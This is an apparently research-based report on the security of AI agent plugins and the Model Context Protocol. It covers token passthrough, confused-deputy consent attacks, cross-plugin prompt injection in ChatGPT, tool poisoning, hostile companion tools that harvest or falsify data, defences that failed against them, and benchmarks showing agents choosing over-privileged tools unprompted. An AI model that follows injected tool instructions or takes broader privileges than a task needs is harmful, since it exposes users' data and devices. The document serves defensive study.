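| Invocation | Whether a particular call may run now | Allow the reading of issues and refuse a pull request that the user did not ask for |
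| Argument | Which values a call may contain | Accept only the name of the public repository |
| Data | Which records a call can reach and where they may go | Keep text from private repositories out of public ones |
| Delegation | How much authority an agent passes to another | Give a helper that reads issues no access to private repositories |

Ordinary scopes mainly restrict kinds of operation, such as reading or writing files. Limits on arguments are harder to enforce from outside the plugin. The July revision helps a little because request headers can now carry arguments that the server selects, as well as the tool's name, so a gateway could check a repository's name there. The gateway would still need to know which repository the user meant.

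### A token passed on to another service

Many remote plugins pass calls on to another service, such as a calendar or a file store. The simplest way to build such a plugin is to let the client obtain a token for that service and send it to the plugin, which forwards it unchanged. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

A plugin that accepts a token not issued for it has no sound basis for deciding who the caller is or what the caller may do. When the plugin passes that token to a calendar service, the service may wrongly assume that the plugin has checked it. The calendar's log may also attribute the request to the wrong source, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen calendar token can use the plugin as a relay for taking data out. If several services accept one another's tokens, an attacker who takes over one can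 use the tokens it receives to enter the others.

The countermeasure is to use two tokens. The plugin accepts only tokens whose audience is the plugin. When it needs the calendar, it acts as an OAuth client and uses a second token issued by the calendar's authorisation server. This prevents tokens from moving between services, but it does not reduce the permissions that either token grants. It also leaves the plugin responsible for matching each incoming user with the right outgoing token and data.

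Asana, which makes project management software, had a failure of tenant isolation, the separation of one customer's data from another's. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could expose one organisation's information to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which rules out a hack, and UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed or exploited the exposed data. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, project metadata, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. The bug could expose data without any prompt injection, even if the model followed its instructions perfectly. A token with the right user, scope and audience can still give access to another company's files if the server does not check who owns each record.

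The July revision makes this check more important in one respect, because anyone who obtains or guesses one of the handles that replaced sessions can try to use it. Servers therefore must not treat having a handle as proof of identity. The Model Context Protocol recommends random handles, stored with a user ID that the server takes from the verified token, so that a different user can't use a stolen handle.

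### Consent given to one client and used by another

A proxy plugin can also misuse a consent that the user really gave. Suppose that a proxy connects many client applications to a file store, and that the file store knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever application is behind the request. The consent can then travel as follows:

1. The owner connects through an honest application and approves the proxy's access at the file store. The file store puts a cookie in her browser to remember this.
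2. An attacker registers another application with the proxy and persuades her to open a link that begins a grant for it.
3. The file store finds the proxy's usual ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy completes the grant and sends an authorisation code to the attacker's application, which can now reach the file store as the owner.

The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It acts for two applications under one ID, so the file store cannot determine which one the owner approved. The attack requires the fixed ID, open registration of new applications, the cookie, and a proxy that does not request consent itself.

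The specification removes the last of these. Before it contacts the file store, the proxy must show its own consent page and record which applications each user has approved. The page must name the application, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one, and must not set the cookie that tracks the grant until the user has approved. These measures work only if the user notices an unfamiliar application on the page.

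### What changed in July 2026

Several of the rules above are older than the current specification. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services to developers, says the resource parameter became mandatory in June 2025 and reports that many implementations still omit both it and the audience check. The July revision leaves authorisation optional and focuses on how clients interact with authorisation servers.

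Its main addition is the comparison in step 6 of the grant. An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and one of them may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server gets the client to send it an authorisation code that an honest server issued. The secret from step 4 does not prevent this, because the client sends it to the attacker along with the code. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) argues that such attacks are more prevalent in MCP because one client connects to many servers, and that the check adds little burden. However, the check does not cover every case, because authorisation servers are only advised to name themselves in their replies, and a client may proceed if a server neither does so nor advertises that it will. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

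Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires clients to store their registration credentials under the issuer that supplied them and never present them to a different authorisation server. The revision deprecates dynamic client registration, the open registration that the proxy attack relies on. Its replacement is a client ID that is a web address, where the authorisation server can read a description of the application. This proves that somebody controls the domain but not which program on a laptop will receive the authorisation code, so a malicious local program can present a well-known application's address and the user will see the well-known name. Dynamic registration remains available to older servers, and under the new policy on removing features it cannot be removed for at least twelve months.

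Support for the revision will take time to spread. Anthropic was still rolling out support across Claude products on the day of release (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

### Asking the user

All these arrangements depend at some point on user approval. The user approves a plugin when installing it and a set of scopes when connecting it, and many hosts also request approval before each tool call. Approval before each call could, in principle, stop an attack that the token permits. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop's default settings would have required the user to confirm each call, including the one that read a private repository.

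Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns of fatigue, saying "it will happen". The likely cause is habituation, in which a person who has approved many harmless requests starts pressing the button without reading. These warnings are a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but neither company gives a measured approval rate or an estimate of how many bad calls a tired user would still catch.

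Narrow scopes can burden users with more approval prompts, since each new scope may require another. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should request only the scopes an operation needs, but the option labelled as recommended adds related scopes that are commonly used together, to save the user some rounds of approval. Very broad requests can also fail, because some users decline a dialog with a long list of permissions. Automatic policy engines are meant to avoid this trade-off by deciding routine calls without asking the user.

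The content of a prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. Supabase advises users to check that the whole call is visible, because a harmful argument could be hidden off screen. A client that offers one-click installation of local plugins must show the entire command, including its arguments, and warn that it will run code on the computer. Few users could judge from a package name and some options whether that code is safe. Servers can also write their own questions for the user. In the maintainers' example, a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" and the user answers yes or no without seeing which files. Under the July rules, a server may send a question only while it is handling a request from the client. This prevents prompts unconnected to any client request, but a question can still leave out information the user needs.

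An approval can also remain in force after the plugin's code changes. If a host always allows read_message and stores only the tool's name, later versions of the plugin keep the permission whatever their code does. A local plugin can change through an update. Some launch commands fetch the newest version of a package every time they run, so the program can change while the command the user approved stays the same. The operator of a remote plugin can replace its code at any time without changing anything on the user's computer.

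Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but this offers limited help. A client has to opt in to these notices, and if it doesn't, it may rely on a stored copy of the list until the expiry time set by the server. A malicious server could send no notice, and an honest one might not send one either if it changed what a function does without changing the list. Scopes can go stale in the same way when a service widens the meaning of a permission without renaming it, which Model Context Protocol lists among common mistakes.

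A host could store a fingerprint of the tool's description, its input format and the package's code with each approval, and ask the user again if any of them changed. That would catch most changes to a local plugin but would also mean more prompts. For a remote plugin, the host can fingerprint only what the server sends, so it would not detect a silent change to the code. The service's operator can still withdraw old approvals. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana reset every connection after repairing its server, and customers who wanted the plugin back had to reconnect it manually.

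## How tools sharing one model lead to privilege escalation

Narrowly scoped tokens and approval prompts restrict one plugin or one call at a time. But an agent usually has several plugins, and a single model reads all their results and chooses every call. Text that arrives through one plugin can therefore trigger an action in another, even if the two are not directly connected.

MCP hosts keep the tools of every configured server in one list, as *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes, and send the model the whole list. Even if the message plugin and the lock plugin run under separate accounts with separate tokens, a guest's message can lead the model to write a call that the host delivers to the lock. A host without its own policy accepts any well-formed call to any listed tool unless the user intervenes.

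*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's context to the memory of a process, which an operating system protects from other processes. It examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar agents: IronClaw, which puts security first; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. They also run the code that controls file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so a fault in handling untrusted text may also defeat the file access check.

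### Twelve paths where the task needs one

Let t₁ to tₙ be the tools that the host offers the model, and let R(t) be the rights behind tool t. Text from any source that the model reads can then reach

R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ … ∪ R(tₙ)

which is the union of the rights of all the tools. "Can reach" means that nothing in the design prevents it, not that the model will always obey the text. Each plugin may hold only the rights it needs while the agent as a whole holds far more than any one task needs.

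Suppose the home assistant has four tools for reading messages, web pages, the calendar and documents, and three tools for sending messages, deleting files and opening the front door. Text from any source could lead to any action, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 paths. The owner asks the assistant to send her sister the time of Saturday's dinner, which is in the calendar. This task needs only the path from the calendar to sending messages, but the other eleven are also open, including the one from web pages to the front door.

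The number of paths grows quickly with the number of tools. A fifth reading tool would add three paths, and a fourth acting tool would add four. An agent with ten of each has a hundred paths.

Twelve is only a rough measure of the danger. Some paths may be harmless, for example if nobody except the owner can write to her calendar. But a tool that only reads can sometimes send data out. To fetch a web page, the assistant has to transmit an address, which can contain text copied from a private message. Counting the web reader as a fourth way to act raises the number of paths to sixteen.

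If the host offered the model only the calendar reader and the message sender, one path for privilege escalation would remain, but the host would first have to infer from the owner's wording which tools she needs.

A single plugin can also have all the capabilities needed to leak data. Noma Security, a firm that sells protection for AI agents, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and have access to sensitive data. Noma counted capabilities rather than attacks, and sampled only popular plugins. Its figure still suggests that an agent with just one plugin would often be able to leak data.

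### Cross-plugin requests in ChatGPT

The problem appeared soon after OpenAI let outside developers add plugins to ChatGPT. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that took private data through these plugins. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison described it as the first working attack of this kind he had seen. The WebPilot plugin fetched a web page containing a prompt injection. ChatGPT then used the Zapier plugin to retrieve the user's latest email from Gmail, and sent the data out with another WebPilot request.

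Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot had no access to the mail, which only Zapier could read, and Zapier had no contact with the hostile page. The attack used WebPilot to carry the data out, so it didn't need a tool for sending or changing anything.

Rehberger (2023) showed in *ChatGPT Plugins* that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin. He suggested the name "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The attacker usually can't see the reply to that request, so the main danger is a request that changes something. Rehberger points out in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that an attacker could also use plugins to read data, because ChatGPT had several ways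 of sending a result to the attacker's server.

At the time, each fix dealt with only one plugin. Zapier added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that an ordinary confirmation link would not have been enough, because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to open the link itself. OpenAI removed Chat with Code, another vulnerable plugin, from its store and published guidance about plugins that do not ask for confirmation. But it was still adding vulnerable plugins, and Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* criticizes the platform for having no general mitigation.

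In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) drew up a taxonomy of possible attacks and then looked for plugins in OpenAI's store that could carry them out. They found many, though a plugin that could carry out an attack is not necessarily doing so. They also judged that OpenAI placed only modest restrictions on outside plugins and had a weak review process.

OpenAI retired ChatGPT plugins in 2024. Many hosts now ask the user before each call, which ChatGPT in 2023 largely left to the plugin. An open protocol has replaced a single company's store, so no one reviewer sees every plugin. Agents can also now access local files and the command line, and Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw. Tools still share one context, and untrusted text in it can now trigger actions that use a wider range of permissions.

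### Instructions in what a tool returns

The route that researchers have studied most is injected content in a tool's result, which Rehberger used. The injected text can come from a source that seems trustworthy, such as a company's own database. In ForcedLeak, a case that Help Net Security takes from Noma's analysis, an attacker submitted instructions through a public web form, and Salesforce stored them in a customer record. When an employee asked the company's Agentforce agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the address of an image.

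*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed when the tools are real. Many earlier tests used simplified stand-ins. The paper's test environment, GrantBox, has ten working MCP servers with a total of 122 tools for managing cloud systems, mail, notes, files and code. The servers run in a container that the researchers can reset after a harmful run.

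A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests for GrantBox. These requests need 5.67 tools on average, from about three servers. The model also wrote 50 malicious requests to steal data, disrupt cloud systems, destroy data, tamper with the user's workspace or exhaust resources, and gave each a plausible reason that fits its context. Zhang and colleagues combined each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which made 500 attacks for each model and each type of agent.

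The tests covered two types of agent. A ReAct agent decides on each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one, so the home assistant would already have the guest's message in its context when choosing its next step. A plan-and-execute agent writes a complete plan before its first call. The guest's message cannot influence that plan because the model has not read it yet, but it may still influence how the model carries out the plan.

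| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

*Attack success rates in GrantBox, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Planning helped three of the models, especially GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with it. Even in the best result, the attacker succeeded in seven attempts out of ten, probably because the model can depart from the plan. Many of these attacks would probably have failed if the host had refused every tool that the plan did not name.

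The paper counts an attack as successful when it achieves the attacker's goal, but gives no explicit rule for deciding when it has. Each malicious request has a list of the tools it should use, so the test may have been whether the agent called them. If so, a failed attempt to delete a database would count as a success, just as an actual deletion would.

The rates were measured under difficult conditions for the models, because the malicious requests were written to suit the available tools and the agents had no added defence. Newer models have since replaced all four. The 4,000 runs also reuse the same 50 attacks, so they are better evidence about these attacks than about injections in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish that, and the order of the models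 largely reverses when the agents use planning.

When the models did resist, they usually asked for confirmation because they recognised that an action was irreversible. In most settings, workspace tampering, such as mislabelling an unfinished task, succeeded most often. A model's own caution therefore seems to protect better against dramatic damage than against small changes that a user may not notice.

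More training on known attacks does not reliably make agents harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in which agents retrained on a larger collection of prompt injections became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

### Instructions in a plugin's own description

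A plugin can also put instructions into the context without returning a result, because the model reads the description of every available tool. In tool poisoning, a plugin's author uses its description to steer the model. For example, a weather tool's description could include an instruction to do something with the mail tool first. The model would read this instruction even if the owner never asked about the weather.

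Sandboxing the weather plugin would not prevent this escalation. A sandbox restricts only what the plugin's code does, and that code may do nothing wrong. The weather plugin needs no access to the mail because the model has it, and the harmful action happens in the mail plugin, which is not malicious.

Skills add to this problem because many consist mainly of written instructions. According to Pirch and colleagues, a skill usually describes how to reach a goal rather than running in a fixed order like a program. The model decides at run time which tools to call, so the same skill can produce different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. That makes a skill hard to judge from a single test. Its effects are also hard to trace afterwards. Help Net Security notes that an observer can see a skill load and later see a file disappear, but can only guess whether a particular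 instruction was the cause.

To measure how common this is, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October for its November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main package directories for JavaScript and Python, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

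The 22% is a share of the components that OX Security had already flagged as suspicious, not of all MCP servers. The published summary doesn't give the number of flagged servers or skills, so readers can't calculate the share of all plugins that contain such instructions. Among the flagged plugins of these two kinds, hostile text was more common than code that runs on installation, and a scanner that examines only code would miss the text.

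OX Security also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills. That is more than the 26% with injection or poisoning, so OX Security must have counted the two separately. Some of the instructions to send data may be legitimate, since a skill for publishing reports has to send them somewhere.

According to the same report, 82% of the servers (which must mean the flagged ones) were malicious in the first version that OX Security observed. This weakens defences that detect changes, such as storing a fingerprint of each approved description, because these servers had no clean version to compare with. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes postmark-mcp, a plugin that had fifteen clean versions before its author added a line of code that sent data out. A fingerprint of the package would have detected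 that change, but someone would still have had to inspect it.

### Escalation without an attacker

Ji and colleagues do not consider agents that exceed their task unprompted. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested agents with no hostile input and found that many used more powerful tools than they needed. In one example, a user asks a question about her calendar. The agent has a tool that reads only the calendar, but it may instead choose one that opens her whole workspace, including her email and files, even though both tools give the right answer.

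Their definition compares the chosen tool with the alternatives still available. Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let Uᵢ be the set of tools that are sufficient for the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing a tool t_h is over-privileged if

∃ t_ℓ ∈ Uᵢ : p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h)

or, in words, if a less privileged tool would still do. Unlike the minimal set of Ji and colleagues, this allows for several equally good ways to complete a task.

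The benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios from eight fields, including databases, health care and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any one of them can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this, and then human reviewers removed unclear cases. The agent has up to five turns. The simulator makes lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent can then retry the same tool, switch to another lower-privilege tool or move to a higher-privilege one. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

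| Model | All scenarios | Bypassing a safety check | Making a lasting change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 44.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 41.4% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 45.7% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
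| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0.9% | 6.6% |

*Share of scenarios with over-privileged tool use. The first column is arithmetic from the rates and scenario counts that Yang and colleagues give for five types of risk; the other two columns are two of those types.*

Two small open models chose excessive privileges in more than half of the scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in about one in forty. The models with low rates also made different mistakes. They seldom skipped a safety check but were more likely to make a permanent change where a temporary one would have been enough.

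GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool in 53 of the 544 scenarios, and about nine tenths of those choices came after a more modest tool had failed. It chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make a model doubt whether the modest tools work, but the test records only the choices, so this explanation remains a guess.

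The benchmark counts an escalation as over-privileged whether it comes at the outset or after two failures, but the later one is easier to defend. Someone who had lost the connection twice might reasonably try something different, and the agent had permission to use all six tools. GPT-5.2 also helped decide which scenarios could be completed with lower-privilege tools, which may have favoured it slightly. The tools were simulated and had clear substitutes for one another, while a real agent has to work out whether a narrower tool would be enough.

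The result still matters for security because an outsider can cause errors. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but a plugin that fails on purpose, or a service that an attacker has overloaded, might push an agent towards broader tools. Neither requires injected instructions, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing. Hosts could reduce the effect by retrying a failed call before reporting the error to the model.

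General safety training does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to choose a less privileged tool for a harmless task such as reading a calendar. Telling the agent to prefer less privileged tools helped, but less so once calls began to fail. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better.

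### One agent acting through another

Dividing the work among several agents can limit privilege escalation, depending on what each agent is allowed to request from the others. If a search agent has only a search tool and a lock agent has only the door lock, no single agent both reads the web and opens the door. This resembles the division of privileges in OpenSSH.

Ji and colleagues tested such a division on AIOS-AutoGen, which combines AutoGen, a framework for groups of cooperating agents, with AIOS, a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs apps. In their scenario, a user who already has a lock agent installs a web browser application from an outside source. The application includes a search agent, and its developer wrote a system prompt, hidden from the user, that tells the agent to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search.

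The user then searches for something. AutoGen broadcasts messages to the whole group, so the search agent's request reaches the lock agent, which calls its UnlockDoor tool. The search agent can get the door unlocked without having access to the lock because it can message an agent that does.

The lock agent is a confused deputy because it has the owner's right to open the door but no reliable way to check whether a request comes from the owner. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the escalation begins with the message to the lock agent, before the door opens, because the search did not require that message.

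The attack also works without a malicious agent. Ji and colleagues placed the instruction in content that a benign search agent retrieved, and that agent passed the instruction on. They repeated the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages directly to one another, so the attacks do not depend on broadcasting. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they do not measure how often other models would comply.

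Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the lock agent accepts any sentence. Similar protection would require a narrower interface between the agents, for instance one that only lets the search agent return results to the user's main agent. Even then, the main agent would read those results as text, which could contain malicious instructions.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such arrangements before deployment. An organisation draws a graph showing which of its agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way, because an agent that only hands out tasks still reads the replies. An agent's "effective autonomy" covers its own actions and those of every agent it can reach in the graph, so the search agent's includes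 unlocking the door.

This gives an upper limit, since a connection does not prove that one agent will obey another. To keep the graph manageable, Parisel leaves out connections whose potential impact falls below a threshold that the organisation chooses. The impact depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation's hierarchy:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here a and b are actions on different resources, D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both, and F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Two resources that share only the top of the hierarchy have D = 0 and an impact of at least 0.5. Two resources in the same division one level down have D = 1 and an impact of at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph would omit the connection between a search agent and a lock agent that work entirely within one division, although the lock agent might be just as likely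 to open the door.

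## How false information passes from one tool to another

A tool can do harm through an agent without causing any extra tool call. Suppose the home assistant has to send the owner's sister the time of Saturday's dinner, but the calendar tool returns nine o'clock instead of seven. The assistant calls only the two tools the task needs and sends the message to the right person, but the sister arrives two hours late.

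### Why a result counts as fact

The host adds the calendar tool's output to the context as text. This text may include the tool's name, but it normally doesn't show where the tool got the information or whether another program changed it on the way. The model then copies the time into the message tool's arguments, which leave out even the calendar's name, and tells the owner in its own words that dinner is at nine.

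The user has little chance of noticing false information. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the mail service, that the service returned three emails, and that they are about the deadline. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, and the user usually can't see the call.

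In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models accept false results from tools. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. They changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer, and counted how often the false content reached the agent's final answer.

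| Tool | False result adopted | Adopted where the model alone had answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

*Averages for plausible false results, from Yang, Song and colleagues.*

The second column of figures is the better evidence of misplaced trust, because a search is meant to supply information the model lacks. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. The models even adopted unrelated values, such as the number 11 as the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of searches. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the plausible falsehoods on a smaller set of questions.

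When agents repeated a false search or calculation result, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning to the user. Without Muse Glimmer, an unusually careful model, the figure falls to 1.5%. Some models detected the problem but still repeated the false result. In the calculation runs where two Qwen models adopted the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and usually included the right number.

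In arithmetic tasks, it also mattered whether false information came from a tool or from the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when the user supplied them. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap. For search results, it made little difference whether the false information came from the tool or the user.

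Errors build up when one tool's result becomes another's input. In tasks where the agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from above 98% with correct results to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false ones.

### How a hostile tool gets between the model and another tool

In those experiments the researchers changed the results themselves, but a hostile plugin normally has no access to what other plugins return, so it needs the model to pass it their data. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, studied how this happens and called the threat cross-tool harvesting and polluting. Harvesting is collecting data that belongs to another tool's work, and polluting is falsifying it.

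The model chooses tools by their descriptions, and many tools need input that takes some preparation. A news tool may require a company's stock ticker, for example, or a search tool may expect its terms in a particular format. If a hostile tool is described as a way to prepare this input, the model can be led to call it just before the victim tool. If it is described as a way to check the victim's output, the model can be led to call it just afterwards. Other hostile tools are described as ways to explain errors or inspect code before it runs. The tool may really provide the service described. In one test, the model used the hostile tool to look up a ticker it already had.

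Li, Cui and colleagues define the attack by two properties. Let S be the agent's context, T\* the set of tools that the model would most probably select, and m the hostile tool. The attack has to raise the chance of selection:

Pr(T\* ∪ {m} | S) ≥ Pr(T\* | S) + ε, where ε > 0

The model is more likely to choose the usual tools together with the hostile one than the usual tools alone. A run with the hostile tool must also look much like an ordinary run. The tool's output has to fit the task and contain nothing out of place, so defences that look for strange text have trouble detecting it.

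A hostile tool's position determines what it can falsify. In one attack, the researchers polluted the input of a victim tool, YoutubeSearch, a real tool for the LangChain agent framework that takes search terms and a number of videos in one line of text. They built a companion tool whose stated purpose was to write this line. When a request concerned a particular election candidate, the companion's server substituted terms about a scandal. YoutubeSearch then worked correctly and returned real videos, but for a search the user had not requested.

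The researchers polluted a victim's output using a tool presented as a validator of financial data. A separate tool fetched the correct share price, the model passed it to the validator, and the validator returned a price 10% higher. The correct price is still in the context, so the host could compare the two numbers. When the input is polluted instead, there is no correct result to compare, and an investigator would have to notice that the search terms don't match the request.

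These attacks reach further than the twitter-mcp and web-research cases, in which an operator falsified only what passed through its own service. Tools can harvest data the same way. For example, a tool that offers to check a location can have an extra argument for the user's current address, and the model fills it in if the address is anywhere in the context. A hostile tool can also load its description from a remote server when the agent starts, so a reviewer who reads the package beforehand may see only a harmless description.

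### What Chord found in 66 tools

To find out how many real tools could become victims, Li, Cui and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each tool, GPT-4o writes sample requests that call for it and two hostile companions, one to run before it and one after. Chord then works in three stages:

1. The Hijacker starts a fresh agent for each of five requests and checks whether the agent calls the companion. If this happens fewer than three times, it rewrites the companion's description and tries again.
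2. The Harvester identifies data that the victim handles, adds an argument that asks for it, and checks whether the agent supplies it.
3. The Polluter makes the companion alter the victim's input or output and checks whether the false data takes effect.

The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, another framework. They excluded those that needed a paid account or a complicated setup, which left 66. They confirmed Chord's successes by hand.

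| Attack | LangChain (37 tools) | Llama-Index (29 tools) | All 66 tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hijacking | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

*Counts from Li, Cui and colleagues; the percentages are arithmetic.*

The paper gives these shares as 75%, 72% and 68%. Its introduction describes the last two as shares of the hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66 tools. The same mistake appears in the 2025 preprint. Among the 50 hijacked tools, harvesting worked on 96% and polluting on 90%.

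A tool counts as vulnerable if an attack from either position worked at least once in five attempts, so the attacks were less reliable than the totals suggest, especially the polluting attacks. In a later test on ten of the hijacked tools, polluting the input succeeded in 18% of attempts and polluting the output in 41%.

The word "vulnerable" is also a little misleading, since the victim tools' code has no flaw that their developers could fix. The study assumes that the agent already has a hostile tool, and it did not search for such tools in the wild. The assumption is reasonable because developers often import tools in bundles and, as OX Security's test submissions showed, repositories review them lightly.

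The hijacking rate varied widely between models. Companions placed before the victim hijacked GPT-4o in 75% of attempts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 58% and the smaller Llama 4 Scout in 26%. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more exposed because they can infer how the companion relates to the victim. Three models are weak evidence for this, and Llama 4 Scout often failed simply because it wrote invalid calls. GPT-4o also wrote the companions, which may have made them particularly effective against it.

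### Defences that Chord defeated

The researchers then added four existing defences, one at a time, and repeated the attacks on the ten tools.

| Defence | What it does | Hijacking, before / after | Polluting, before / after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 78% / 73% | 18% / 41% |
| AirGap | Removes data that a call does not need | 66% / 74% | 11% / 47% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the request does not need | 67% / 57% | 13% / 43% |
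| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data, not instructions | 60% / 79% | 19% / 35% |
| Injection detector | Classifies tool results as safe or unsafe | 77% / 76% | 20% / 29% |

*Success rates from Li, Cui and colleagues, rounded. "Before" and "after" give the companion's position relative to the victim.*

No defence came close to stopping the attacks. With ten tools and five attempts on each, most of the differences could be chance. In six of eight comparisons, harvesting succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Spotlighting tells the model not to follow instructions in tool results, and the detector searches the results for such instructions, but these results contained none. AirGap leaves data in place if it seems relevant to the request, and the companions made sure that it did.

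The researchers consider the tool filter the most effective of the four, but it sometimes removed the victim tool too. When a user asked for share prices, the filter discarded both the hostile companion and the search engine that would have answered the question. A companion could also get past the filter if its description presented it as necessary.

IsolateGPT and ACE, which are more elaborate designs, also failed in demonstrations with taxi fares. IsolateGPT runs tools in separate compartments, but its planner reads their descriptions, and in ten runs it consistently placed the hostile tool directly after the real fare tool. IsolateGPT asks the user before data moves between compartments, but a request to pass a fare to a fare calculator would hardly seem suspicious. ACE first plans with imaginary tools, then matches them to installed ones by comparing descriptions. It selected a hostile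 copy instead of the real tool because the copy's description was closer to the plan.

### False memories

A false result normally disappears from the context when a session ends, but many agents save notes for later sessions or search a retrieval database for stored text close in meaning to the current request. If the home assistant saves the note "family dinners start at nine", it may repeat the mistake for months after the calendar tool is working again.

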